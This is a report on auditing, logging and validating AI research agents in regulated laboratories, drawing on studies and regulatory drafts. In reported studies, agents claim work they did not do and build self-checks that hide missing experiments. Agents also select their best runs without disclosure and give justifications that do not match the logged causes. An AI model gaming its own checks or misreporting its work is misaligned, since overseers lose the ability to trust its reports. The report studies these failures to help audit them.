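Missing events are harder to find than false ones, because there is no entry to examine. The agent's log would have no entry if the chemist had turned a dial on the heating block during the second night, or if a script had sent commands to the block without going through the recorder. Numbering the entries helps to reveal a deleted one, but an event that never reached the recorder leaves no gap in the numbers. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness "an explicit non-goal" of their system. They suggest that special hardware could later prove that the recording software was running unmodified, which would make the software harder to bypass.

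Ordinary records have large gaps even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the use of a scanning probe microscope from about 118,000 saved records covering 2023 to 2026. The files left out failed operations and unsaved adjustments. About half the measurement time fell outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., but the archive did not show whether a person or a program had been in control. It also did not record probe changes. The researchers used jumps in the calibration values to divide the archive into 360 periods, or 489 with a more sensitive threshold, but they could not confirm which breaks were real probe replacements. They recommend logging every action, including previews, retries and aborted measurements.

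A log can also be incomplete because its scope is too narrow. In Toronto, Liu and colleagues counted 20 injections toward the campaign's limit. The instrument made another 12 outside the campaign, 11 before the researcher approved the campaign and one to develop the method. All 12 had an ordinary explanation, but a log confined to the approved campaign would have omitted them from the total of 32.

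### Comparing the log with other records

A laboratory can look for missing entries by comparing the agent's log with records that the agent does not control. Some useful comparisons for the chemist's screen would be:

| Independent record | What to compare | What might reveal a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The heating block's own temperature history | Each heating run with an instruction in the log | A run with no instruction |
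| The stock of vials | Vials used with experiments logged | 57 of 96 vials left, when 37 experiments should leave 59 |
| Door and computer logins | Staff presence with manual actions logged | A login to the heating block's computer with no matching entry |
| Stored instrument files | Each file with a logged measurement | A file that belongs to no experiment |

Each of these mismatches would need an explanation, though none would prove tampering. Someone may have dropped two vials, or logged in to install an update. Software could run the comparisons every night and pass any differences to a person, since it is easier to get an explanation the next morning than two years later. The OECD position paper separately requires laboratories to have a system for detecting unusual or risky activity by users, within the limits of national labour law.

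The comparison is reliable only if the second record is independent of the first. If the block's temperature history reached the archive through the harness, one fault in the harness could remove an event from both records. The block should send its history directly to storage, and the agent should have no permission to change the stored history. Even then, some actions leave no trace in either record, so if the chemist briefly opened a vial, only the chemist could report it.

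### Recomputing processed results

A complete and unaltered log can still contain a wrong yield, because software calculates yields from the instrument's readings. In its answer of 10 August 2026 on relational databases, the OECD also expects a laboratory to show how data flow through the system and whether processed values trace back reliably to the raw data. The laboratory must control the keys that link tables and protect triggers and stored procedures, which are small programs inside the database. A trigger can change one value automatically when another changes, so a log of users' actions might miss the cause of a new yield. The extent of these controls should match the risk to the data.

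Penkov and Shen built a practical version of this check. They first traced 26 numbers that people had entered by hand in six studies. Thirteen matched the output of the stored instrument files, four differed, and nine had no output to compare with. Their redesigned notebook stores each value with its source file, the version of the software that read it, and any selection or formula behind it. A program can then reread the file and flag any number that no longer matches. In two later studies recorded by agents, every stored value matched its source file. The test was small and run by the system's own developers, but it shows that a laboratory can automate the comparison.

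When a study closes, the OECD expects the laboratory to lock its archived electronic records so that nobody can alter or delete them undetected. For an agent-run study, the archivist would need to lock the software versions and formulas along with the readings so that an inspector could later repeat the calculations.

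## What auditors can reconstruct from full logs

A complete, correctly ordered log can run to thousands of pages, and an auditor has to work out from it who decided what, and why. The closest real test of this comes from an X-ray laboratory that kept every message between a scientist and a team of AI agents.

### Three sessions at an X-ray beamline

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, describe three sessions at a Brookhaven National Laboratory beamline, a measuring station fed by a powerful X-ray source. For more than 50 active hours, one scientist and a team of AI agents mapped thin films of nanoparticles. The particles in the main sample were tiny rods, some lying flat and some standing on end. The scientist wanted to find where each arrangement occurred and where the boundaries between them lay.

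A lead agent turned the scientist's requests into tasks for four specialist agents, which operated the beamline, analysed the data, steered the measurements and drew live plots. The agents ran mainly on the model Claude Opus 4.8. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model used in many Bayesian optimisers, picked each measurement point, while the scientist and the agents decided what it should search for.

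Over the three sessions, the scientist requested 23 changes to the running search, such as a new objective, noise model or search region. In the second session, the scientist switched the search from the brightest spots to the edge of a region, and the modified program made its first measurement 21 minutes after the request. Under GLP, changes like these would probably have needed signed protocol amendments, so the audit covers decisions an inspector would care about.

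### From messages to chains of events

The transcripts contained 4,794 messages and about 6.6 million tokens, more than most inspectors could read closely. An auditing agent running on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, worked through them in five steps.

1. It labelled each message by its main purpose, such as an idea, a decision, a finding or a correction. Two raters did this separately with the senders' names hidden. Both were the same model, given differently worded instructions.
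2. It listed the individual contributions, called events, in each relevant message. If only one of two passes found an event, two of three further checks had to confirm it.
3. It linked the events. A decision might take up an idea or rely on a finding. A correction pointed to the original mistake, to whoever first caught it and to the message that reported the fix.
4. It searched forward from each idea to see whether anyone adopted, deferred or declined it, and whether anyone later reversed that decision.
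5. It connected decisions to changes in the code. The transcripts held the edits that agents made with their editing tools, including the old text, the new text, the author and the time.

Full logs let auditors trace how an idea led to a decision, a code change and a result. In one case, the scientist noticed that measurement 460 seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent passed the question to the analysis agent, whose first script missed the peak. The analysis agent then saw roughly where the peak was on a plot and wrote a second script that located it. The team later used the peak to guide the search. A conventional record might have contained only the final script and the new search settings.

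### Who proposed, decided and made mistakes

| Share of | Scientist | Lead agent | Specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 16–19% | 67–72% | 11–17% |
| Ideas | 20–21% | 49–57% | 22–31% |
| Decisions | 31–38% | 53–58% | 8–11% |
| Errors introduced | 5–6% | 45–61% | 28–40% |
| Errors first caught | 9–20% | 41–48% | 33–51% |

The agents made most of the decisions, but the scientist had more influence than one would expect from the number of messages they sent. When someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, it was the scientist 51 to 55 percent of the time. Between 48 and 61 percent of the scientist's ideas led to a change in the code, compared with 36 to 45 percent of the lead agent's. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three sessions.

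Between 44 and 52 percent of all decisions drew on another participant's idea, finding or correction. A record that names only the chooser would omit that participant. A laboratory that wants to trace responsibility should also record who proposed the option, especially when a person approved an agent's suggestion.

The audit found no earlier idea or evidence behind 206 of the 1,633 decisions, or about one in eight. The auditing agent may have missed some links that are in the transcripts. In other cases, perhaps nobody wrote the reason down, and a full log preserves only the reasons that people and agents state.

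In 59 to 68 percent of the corrections, at least two participants had a part in making, catching or fixing the mistake. The scientist's errors were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught most of them. The lead agent had a smaller memory in the second session, which may have affected its work. The software condensed the lead agent's earlier messages 21 times in that session, compared with once or twice in the others, and the specialist agents corrected many of its statements about their own programs.

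### The setting and the instrument

An error in the third session shows why an auditor should not treat a logged setting as a record of what happened. The search program had a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurement points, and the lead agent checked and confirmed this setting. The scientist saw on the live plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The steering agent then found and corrected the fault in the program.

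An auditor who had only the settings file and the lead agent's message would have concluded that the instrument could take steps of 0.01 mm, but the measured positions contradicted both. A short script comparing the smallest distance between measured points with the configured step size would probably have revealed the discrepancy sooner.

### How well people agreed with the audit

Language models produced nearly all the labels and links, so Luthra and colleagues had two people label samples by hand. On 60 messages, one annotator chose the same label as the audit 53 percent of the time. Cohen's κ, a common measure of agreement, corrects such a figure for luck:

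κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which was about 16 percent for these messages. κ was therefore (0.53 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.44. κ between the two annotators was only slightly higher, at 0.47. Although the sample included 17 messages chosen because they were hard to label, people still seem to disagree often about whether a message is, for example, an idea or a decision.

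The chains matter more for tracing responsibility. A chain counts as confirmed only if every link is correct, including the name credited with each step. One annotator confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains (86 percent) and 8 of 13 randomly chosen decision chains (62 percent). Because the second sample is so small, the true rate for decision chains could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 86 percent.

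Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, checked all 392 correction chains and 450 decision chains and confirmed 79 to 87 percent. But the published counts for the 13 decision chains that the annotator checked imply that each model accepted all five that the annotator had rejected. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a chain is right.

Luthra and colleagues also recalculated their main results using only the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed. The share of decisions that drew on another participant fell to 37–46 percent, while the share of corrections that involved several participants barely changed, at 58–70 percent. This check is useful, but it would not have removed the five chains that only the person rejected.

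All of this evidence comes from one beamline, one scientist and one agent platform. The annotators' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so they may already have been familiar with the transcripts. Outsiders can get the full audit data only on request, subject to the facility's security policy. An inspector could reasonably use an audit like this as an index to the transcripts, but should read the original messages before holding anyone responsible for a particular decision.

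### What actions alone reveal

Most laboratories have no such transcripts, but an auditor can reconstruct some of what users did from saved instrument files. Kalinin and colleagues studied a microscope archive and classified each image by how it differed from the one before. A "retry", for example, meant that the user had imaged the same spot again with different control settings. In 604 sessions that people appeared to have run by hand, retries made up 19 percent of the measurements and 32 percent of the measuring time.

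Each retry presumably means the user thought the last image was not good enough. The files record the new settings but not what was wrong with the old image. After a third of the retries, the user moved to a different spot. Kalinin and colleagues sensibly guess that these users had given up, but they might also have moved on because they had just got a satisfactory image.

The researchers looked at the timing of the measurements to work out whether a person or a program had been in control. Software tends to repeat measurements at regular intervals, while people pause to look at images and adjust the controls. This method could probably identify a simple script, but it would do less well with a language-model agent that also pauses for varying periods before its next step.

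Differences in the microscope's probe and its contact with the sample explained most of the apparent link between room temperature and the frequency at which the probe vibrated. Only about a fifth of the records named a material, and none identified the probe, so an auditor could easily have mistaken a change of equipment for an effect of temperature.

Kalinin and colleagues conclude that saved files record actions and outcomes but not the reasons for the actions. They propose that AI-controlled instruments log the goal, the evidence, the candidate actions, the action chosen and any human override. Researchers would write down reasons only for consequential choices, such as modifying a sample or stopping an experiment, because explaining every adjustment would take too much time.

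### What a finished report hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs reveal beyond the finished report. They collected machine-learning projects from two AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it, and looked for four faults: choosing unsuitable test problems, letting test data leak into training, misusing a measure of success, and running many experiments but reporting only the best. For each fault, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault.

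A language model then audited the cases. Given only the paper, it classified 51 percent of them correctly, about the same as chance. Given the logs and code as well, it classified 74 percent correctly. The share of faulty cases it detected rose from 47 to 78 percent, and its false alarm rate fell from 44 to 30 percent.

That is still too many false alarms for an auditor working alone. If 10 of 100 studies had a fault, the auditor would flag about 35 studies at these rates, and only about 8 of those would be faulty. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults by hand and altered the logs to match, and real faults may be harder to see in the logs.

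Agents may not keep good records even when asked to. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems from scientists connected mainly with US national laboratories. All the work was computational. The agents received the rules in advance, including a requirement that every number in the paper trace back to a log. An AI judge found that 114 of the 135 papers failed its integrity check. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not completed. The files or records were inadequate in 128 cases, with missing items including time-stamped plans and separate training logs for each random seed.

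Lee and colleagues also read the step-by-step records of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. One agent planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the program that launched the runs, and then built its completion check from that program's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. An auditor could find the missing experiments only by comparing the runs with the original plan, which is a good reason to store a signed protocol where the agent cannot rewrite it.

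The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and the exact pass rates depend on which model judges. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers as GPT-6 Astra had.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

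A wrong number in an agent's report may still come from the agent's own files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. In the chemist's screen, the equivalent would be reporting the yield from toluene as the yield from acetonitrile.

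Searching the files for the number would not catch this, because the number is there. In the labelled sample, such a search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the files. If C is the set of words around the claim and E the set of words that label the file entry, the score is

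s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose the report's sentence has four relevant words: "mean", "yield", "toluene" and "screen". A file entry containing the same number has five: "screen", "toluene", "yield", "final" and "percent". They share three words, so the score is 3 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.67. A heater reading with the same value but none of the same words would score zero.

The program then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. It certifies the claim only if the real number scores at least 0.12 and higher than all ten of the others. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified.

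The program certified only about a quarter of all the claims, though most of the others were traceable too. A quality assurance unit could use it to decide which numbers to check by hand, as long as nobody treated an uncertified number as false. A language model given the same evidence found more of the traceable claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

### Which agent and which step

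Luthra and colleagues traced the error to a message that introduced it in 356 of their 392 corrections. That is encouraging, but a participant had already pointed out the mistake in each case, and the audit was not designed to find errors that nobody caught during the sessions. Luthra and colleagues note that automatically identifying the responsible agent and the faulty step remains difficult in other research on teams of agents.

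Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. In the minimum-step case, someone's faulty code created the error, and the lead agent let it continue by later confirming the setting without checking its effect. In the two-agent version of experiment 37, the lead agent chose acetonitrile, the sub-agent chose 120 °C, and the chemist signed a grant that allowed both. Changing any of these three steps would have prevented the accident. A log can show the order of the steps, but someone still has to decide which of them a competent participant should have done differently.

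The faulty step may also come long before the visible failure. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents carry out machine-learning research. In one of the three that failed, the agent made an error while building a standard method for comparison. It then kept simplifying the work instead of fixing the error, and the attempt did not fail until the evaluation stage. An investigator who worked backward from the final result and stopped at the first problem would have blamed the wrong step.

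### Stated reasons and actual causes

The record of experiment 37 shows what happened and the reasons the agent gave. Auditors will find it harder to determine what caused the choice. The cause may be those reasons, or it may be a habit from the agent's training, the wording of its instructions or the order of the options in its prompt.

Another attempt that Trehan and Chopra describe shows how an agent's explanation can differ from the logged events. The plan called for a complex method, but the agent ran into time limits when training had completed only 1 percent of its steps. It then switched to a simpler method, which it described as more efficient and in line with leading research. The log is evidence that the time limit triggered the switch, and the agent's claim about leading research sounds more like a justification.

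An experimenter can test what causes a choice by changing one thing and seeing whether the choice changes. Luo and colleagues did this by asking each of the two AI research systems to choose four of 20 datasets, which they gave meaningless names and listed in a new random order each time. One of the systems took the first four on the list in 82 percent of the 945 runs where it made a choice. Choosing at random would produce that result about once in 4,845 runs.

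The other system responded to earlier results. It made 47 percent of its choices from the easiest group when the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, and 18 percent when the prompt left those scores out.

In a third experiment, each system had to pick the most promising of five finished projects. Good practice is to choose by training and validation results and to keep the test results for a final check. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, so that the project with the best training results had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. The test scores clearly influenced one system. After the reversal, it chose the project with the best training results in 32 percent of trials, down from 82 percent, and the project with the worst training results in 49 percent, up from zero.

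None of these causes would have been obvious from the log of a single run, which would show only a list of datasets and the four chosen. The pattern appeared only across hundreds of runs with one detail changed. To apply the same method to experiment 37, the chemist would have to rerun the saved prompt, which causes other problems when models change.

Luo and colleagues tested what drove the systems' choices but did not test whether the systems explained those choices correctly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which found that a model's written reasoning need not reflect the process behind its answer. They also cite 2026 work by Eulig in which research agents could defend mechanisms that their own data contradicted. The 2023 studies show that explanations can differ from the actual causes of answers, but they used models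 that are now several generations old and do not establish how often this happens in the agents that laboratories use today.

For some machines, there is little doubt that the logged reason for a choice is the real one. Ding and colleagues note in their survey that early "robot scientists" such as Adam, which studied yeast genes, logged their hypotheses in a form that other software could read. A statistical optimiser's score also explains its choice, since the program picks the option with the highest score. But a language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the choice.

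### How much of the reason GLP needs

GLP requires enough information to reconstruct a study, and where it requires a reason, a stated one is enough. Suppose a study director lowers a dose and writes that the animals were losing weight. An inspector can check the weights, the date and the signature, but not whether the director was also worried about finishing on time. People also misjudge their own motives, and Part 58 does not require them to prove what their motives were.

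An inspector can check an agent's explanation in much the same way. The inspector can look up the first 36 yields and see whether they had levelled off near 61 percent, as the agent wrote. The record also shows that neither the prompt nor a search had given the agent the boiling points when it chose acetonitrile. This is enough to suggest what the laboratory should change, even if nobody learns why the model made that choice.

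An inspector can question a study director, who may remember something that never reached the notebook, and a director who signs a false reason risks a penalty. An agent's explanation lacks both safeguards, so the laboratory should give it less weight than a signed human reason and rely more on the parts it can check against data.

Causes matter more when the chemist wants to predict what the agent will do next. If the updated model tends to raise temperatures whenever yields stop improving, correcting the prompt for one screen may not prevent a similar accident in another. Even a perfect reconstruction of experiment 37 would not reveal this tendency, so the laboratory would need to test the agent as well as keep the records that GLP requires.

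An auditor with a complete record can usually identify selective reporting without knowing the agent's motives. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely disclosed the selection. Without the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. The auditor needed the results of all the runs to establish this.

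## Validating an agent whose model changes and whose answers vary

Testing an agent is useful only if it behaves in the study much as it did in the test. Laboratories have the same concern about ordinary software, so they validate it before relying on it. Validation is harder with a language-model agent because the agent can answer the same prompt differently each time and its supplier may replace the model.

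### What validation establishes

Section 11.10(a) of Part 11 (eCFR) requires validation to ensure "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance". To validate software that stores rats' weights from a balance, for example, laboratory staff first write down what the software must do and what counts as a pass. They then weigh reference masses and check the stored values, unplug the network during a transfer, and try to change an entry without leaving a trace.

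An inspector who reads that rat 17 weighed 312 grams has to trust that the software stored what the balance measured. If nobody tested the software, the laboratory has no evidence that this entry, or any other weight the software handled, is right. Part 58 also requires laboratories to test any equipment that generates, measures or assesses data. *Guidelines for the Acquisition and Processing of Electronic Raw Data* (2025), by AGIT, a Swiss working group of GLP authorities and companies, treats validated systems as a prerequisite for handling electronic raw data.

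An agent-run laboratory has to validate its recorder, which staff can test like any other software. If the recorder passes, an entry showing that the agent proposed 120 °C at 02:14:05 is good evidence that it did, even if nobody has validated the agent. A validated recorder is enough to answer most questions about who did what. The laboratory also has to validate the agent when a study's conclusions depend on the agent choosing well, or when a bad choice could hurt someone.

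### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T controls how random the draw is. Suppose the agent is about to write a heating temperature, and the only plausible tokens are "80", with a score of 2, and "120", with a score of 1. If T is 1, the model writes "120" about 27 percent of the time. If T is 0.5, it does so about 12 percent of the time. If T is 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. One different token early on can change everything that follows, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

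A hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the temperature set to zero, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 comes to 0, while (1,000 − 1,000) + 1 comes to 1. Real models use more digits, but the order still affects the last few. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is, and the software may add the numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This changes the scores of the possible next tokens only slightly, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen. A chemist who repeats a request could therefore get a different experiment because of other customers' use of the server.

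Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in 2025. They sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

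The team then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, have since added similar modes. A laboratory that runs its own model can get repeatable answers this way if it also fixes the random seed, software and hardware. A laboratory that uses a hosted model usually cannot, because the provider controls the batches and the arithmetic.

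Even a perfectly repeatable model gives the same answer only when it gets the same input, and an agent's input rarely repeats. Web searches return new pages, measurements vary, and messages from other agents arrive in a different order. A repeatable model can also make the same mistake every time, such as choosing acetonitrile at 120 °C.

Variation in an agent's answers also lets a laboratory pick the one it likes. The Swiss guideline deals with a similar problem in chromatography, where an analyst may process the same run three times with different settings before the peaks look right. AGIT expects the laboratory to keep all intermediate results and justify its selection for the final report. By the same reasoning, a chemist who regenerated an agent's proposal four times and sent the fifth version to the robot should keep all five and record why they chose the last.

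### Rerunning an old choice

Because answers vary, the chemist would learn very little from rerunning the prompt for experiment 37 once. Suppose the chemist runs it 20 times on each version of the model. The old version picks acetonitrile at 120 °C twice, and the new version picks it 11 times. If the two versions behaved alike, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about one of 170 such comparisons, so the update probably made the choice more likely. But because the old version also picked it sometimes, the reruns cannot establish what that version would have picked that night.

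Providers may not keep an old version available long enough for this comparison. Anthropic withdrew the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a year after releasing it. According to AGIT, Swiss law requires GLP laboratories to keep raw data for at least ten years. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it did not promise that customers could keep using them.

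What a laboratory can archive depends on who runs the model:

| | Open model on the laboratory's own computers | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, and the file that converts text into tokens | Version name and the provider's notices of changes |
| Software | The program that runs the model, its libraries and drivers | Only the laboratory's own harness |
| Run | Full inputs, outputs, tool results, settings and seed | Full inputs, outputs, tool results and any settings the provider reveals |
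| Test of behaviour | Fixed prompts with their original answers, to check a restored copy | Repeated runs of important prompts, made before the model's retirement |
| Use in a later inspection | Reading the records and rerunning the model | Reading the records and the saved reruns |

The weights of an open model take up fairly little storage. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and one with a trillion needs 1 TB at one byte per parameter. Running the model again after eight years may be harder than storing it. The old drivers may not work with new processors, which may also add numbers in a different order. The laboratory should therefore restore the archived copy from time to time and compare its answers with the saved ones.

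With a hosted model, the laboratory has to make its reruns before the provider retires the model. It could repeat the prompt for any unusual choice 20 times on the same day and archive the results. With a 100,000-token prompt, it would send the provider two million tokens for each choice, so this makes sense only for a few important ones. If the laboratory learned that the model would soon be retired, it could do the same for every choice its report relied on.

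A laboratory can still comply with GLP if it cannot rerun an agent's decision. It cannot go back and repeat a rat's day-28 weighing either, so GLP requires good records of the original. Losing access to the model that made the decision mainly makes it harder to investigate why the agent behaved as it did and whether it would do so again.

### Freezing the model

One approach to validation is to stop the model from changing. PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, takes this approach in its draft of *Annex 22*, a proposed European annex on AI in the manufacture of medicines. The draft covers only models whose parameters stay fixed during use. Before putting a model into operation, the manufacturer places it, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control. Staff then document every change and decide whether the model needs retesting. They must fully justify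 any decision not to retest. The manufacturer also needs a way to detect unauthorised changes.

A laboratory that runs an open model can meet these conditions by checking the hash of the weights before each run. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that change control cannot respond if the customer never learns that a hosted model has changed.

The customer could look for hidden changes by sending the model the same 20 prompts every morning, but this would probably miss small ones. If an update altered one answer in ten, and the answers were otherwise repeatable, the check would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one altered answer. If the update altered one answer in 100, the chance would be 18 percent. Random variation in the answers would make small changes even harder to recognise.

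Even a frozen model can become unsuitable if people start using it for something else. Bhandari (2026), a consultant, describes such a case in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A pharmaceutical company had an AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems, and staff approved each rating. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When a report from the packaging site lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated the problem low or medium, even if it should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the person approving it. Bhandari's team found the fault only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

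In the chemist's laboratory, moving the agent from one type of reaction to another would be a comparable change. The model version in the log would stay the same, so the laboratory would need a written description of the tasks it had tested the agent on.

### Testing the whole system

A second approach is to accept that answers vary and measure how often the whole system fails. The laboratory first defines the task and what counts as a failure. For the chemist's agent, a failure might be a proposal to heat a solvent above its boiling point in a sealed vial. Staff write realistic test situations, each with its own reaction, available solvents and earlier results. They run the agent on these in its usual harness and check its proposals without carrying them out.

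If the agent fails in a proportion p of such situations, its chance of getting through n independent situations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 percent, the laboratory needs enough situations to make 0.99ⁿ no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the agent has to pass 299 situations without a single failure. If the laboratory's test plan allows one failure, it needs 473.

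| Highest acceptable failure rate | Situations to pass with no failures | Chance of at least one failure in 96 experiments at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 99 percent |
| 1 percent | 299 | 62 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 9 percent |

The last column suggests that even a 1 percent limit would be too loose for an agent that works overnight with sealed vials. Yet an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would have only a 22 percent chance of passing the test, which requires 299 situations without a failure.

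The situations have to differ from one another. Running 30 prompts ten times each produces 300 answers and is a good way to measure how much the answers vary, but it covers only 30 situations. Under draft Annex 22, each relevant subgroup of the test data should also be large enough for reliable statistics. To test the 1 percent limit separately for each of six classes of solvent, the laboratory would need 1,794 situations.

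The PIC/S draft also requires test data that was not used to develop the model. Drapeau argues that users of large commercial models cannot prove that they meet this requirement, because they cannot inspect the training data. The draft partly addresses this problem by allowing a manufacturer to collect test data after training has finished. A laboratory could write new test situations after the model's release, but it would still have to keep them out of the provider's later training data.

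Choosing an acceptable failure rate is difficult too. Under the draft, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured their staff's error rate. For a fair comparison, the laboratory could give several chemists the same situations as the agent, but this would take much of the time the agent was meant to save.

If people check the agent's proposals, the test should include those people. Drapeau compares this with how drug companies test sterile filling. Staff do their usual work with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug, so the test covers the room, the equipment and the operators together. Drapeau would qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess the combination when any part changes. This makes sense for a system that stays the same for a year,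 but a laboratory whose supplier updated the model every month would have to repeat its tests every month.

### Validating only the limits around the agent

The third approach is to leave the agent unvalidated and validate the software between it and the equipment. In the chemist's screen, that software could enforce the boiling-point limit for sealed vials. With two solvents, staff could test every whole degree from 60 to 120 °C, a total of 122 combinations. They would also try a missing solvent name, a temperature in Fahrenheit and a repeated command.

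The laboratory must also check that the equipment carries out instructions correctly. AGIT gives the example of an instrument that no longer reads its measurement sequence correctly after a software update. Staff should assess such updates in advance and revalidate where necessary. In the chemist's laboratory, they would need to confirm after any update to the harness or the heating block that a request for 80 °C still led to 80 °C.

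These tests stay valid when the supplier changes the model, because the limits apply whatever the agent proposes. For the chemist's screen, this approach offers the most protection for the least work. A bad proposal within the limits would waste a vial and some time, and the chemist could confirm the best conditions by repeating the experiment.

Limits are not enough when an agent can spoil a study without breaking them. Suppose an agent in a feeding study decides which tissue slides a pathologist will examine for tumours. It could choose only permitted slides and still miss most of the tumours. To show that the agent chooses well, the laboratory would need to freeze the model and test it statistically. Alternatively, the pathologist could examine every slide and use the agent's selection only to decide which to read first.

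### What regulators ask for in late 2026

Regulators have begun to write rules for AI, but most of these rules concern the manufacture of medicines or are still drafts.

| Text | Status | Does it apply to GLP studies? | Does it require a record of the model version or prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 11 | In force | Yes, for studies submitted to the FDA | Neither by name; requires a revision history for system documentation |
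| FDA draft guidance on AI, January 2025 | Draft | Yes, if AI output supports a regulatory decision | Recommends describing how software versions were tracked; no log of prompts |
| FDA guidance on computer software assurance, September 2025 | Final, non-binding | No, it concerns the manufacture of medical devices | No specific provision for either |
| FDA and EMA principles, January 2026 | Published, non-binding | Yes, in general terms | Traceable documentation, with no list of fields |
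| EU Annex 11, revised | Draft | No, manufacturing only | Leaves AI models to Annex 22 |
| EU Annex 22 | Draft | No, manufacturing only | Control of changes to the model; prompts not mentioned |
| Swiss GLP guideline, April 2025 | Published, non-binding | Yes, directly | Neither by name; requires assessment of software changes |

The most relevant US text is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, including in non-clinical studies, so it would probably apply to the selection of tissue slides for a safety study. It excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to the chemist's screen.

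The FDA's draft sets out seven steps. The company defines the question, defines the model's role, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible in that role, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough. Risk depends on how much the answer relies on the model and on how serious a wrong answer would be. In one example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full each vial of a drug is, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. A wrong answer would still be serious, but the risk is medium because the company relies less on the model.

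In the slide example, the risk would be high if the pathologist saw only the slides the agent chose, and lower if the pathologist read them all. If the evidence for a model is too weak, the FDA suggests adding other evidence, testing more rigorously, adding controls, changing the approach or narrowing the model's role.

For higher-risk models, the draft recommends describing the architecture, parameters and training data. A laboratory that rents a commercial model often cannot get this information. The recommendations on testing are easier to follow, and include reporting performance with confidence intervals, considering repeatability studies, and testing people and AI together when both take part in a decision. If a later change affects performance, the company may have to repeat some of the steps.

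Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed the guidance as unfinished in mid-2026. A final version may have a different title because, according to the FDA (2026), US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

The FDA's September 2025 guidance on computer software assurance recommends matching the amount of testing to the harm a software failure could cause. That approach would suit an agent-run laboratory, but the guidance covers software used to make medical devices or run their quality systems. The FDA's drug centre also plans a supplement for AI-based systems, to cover drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). Neither scope includes GLP studies.

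In the ten principles they released on 14 January, the FDA (2026) and the EMA also favour testing the complete system, including how people work with it, and re-evaluating it periodically. The principles are too general to determine how many tests a laboratory should run.

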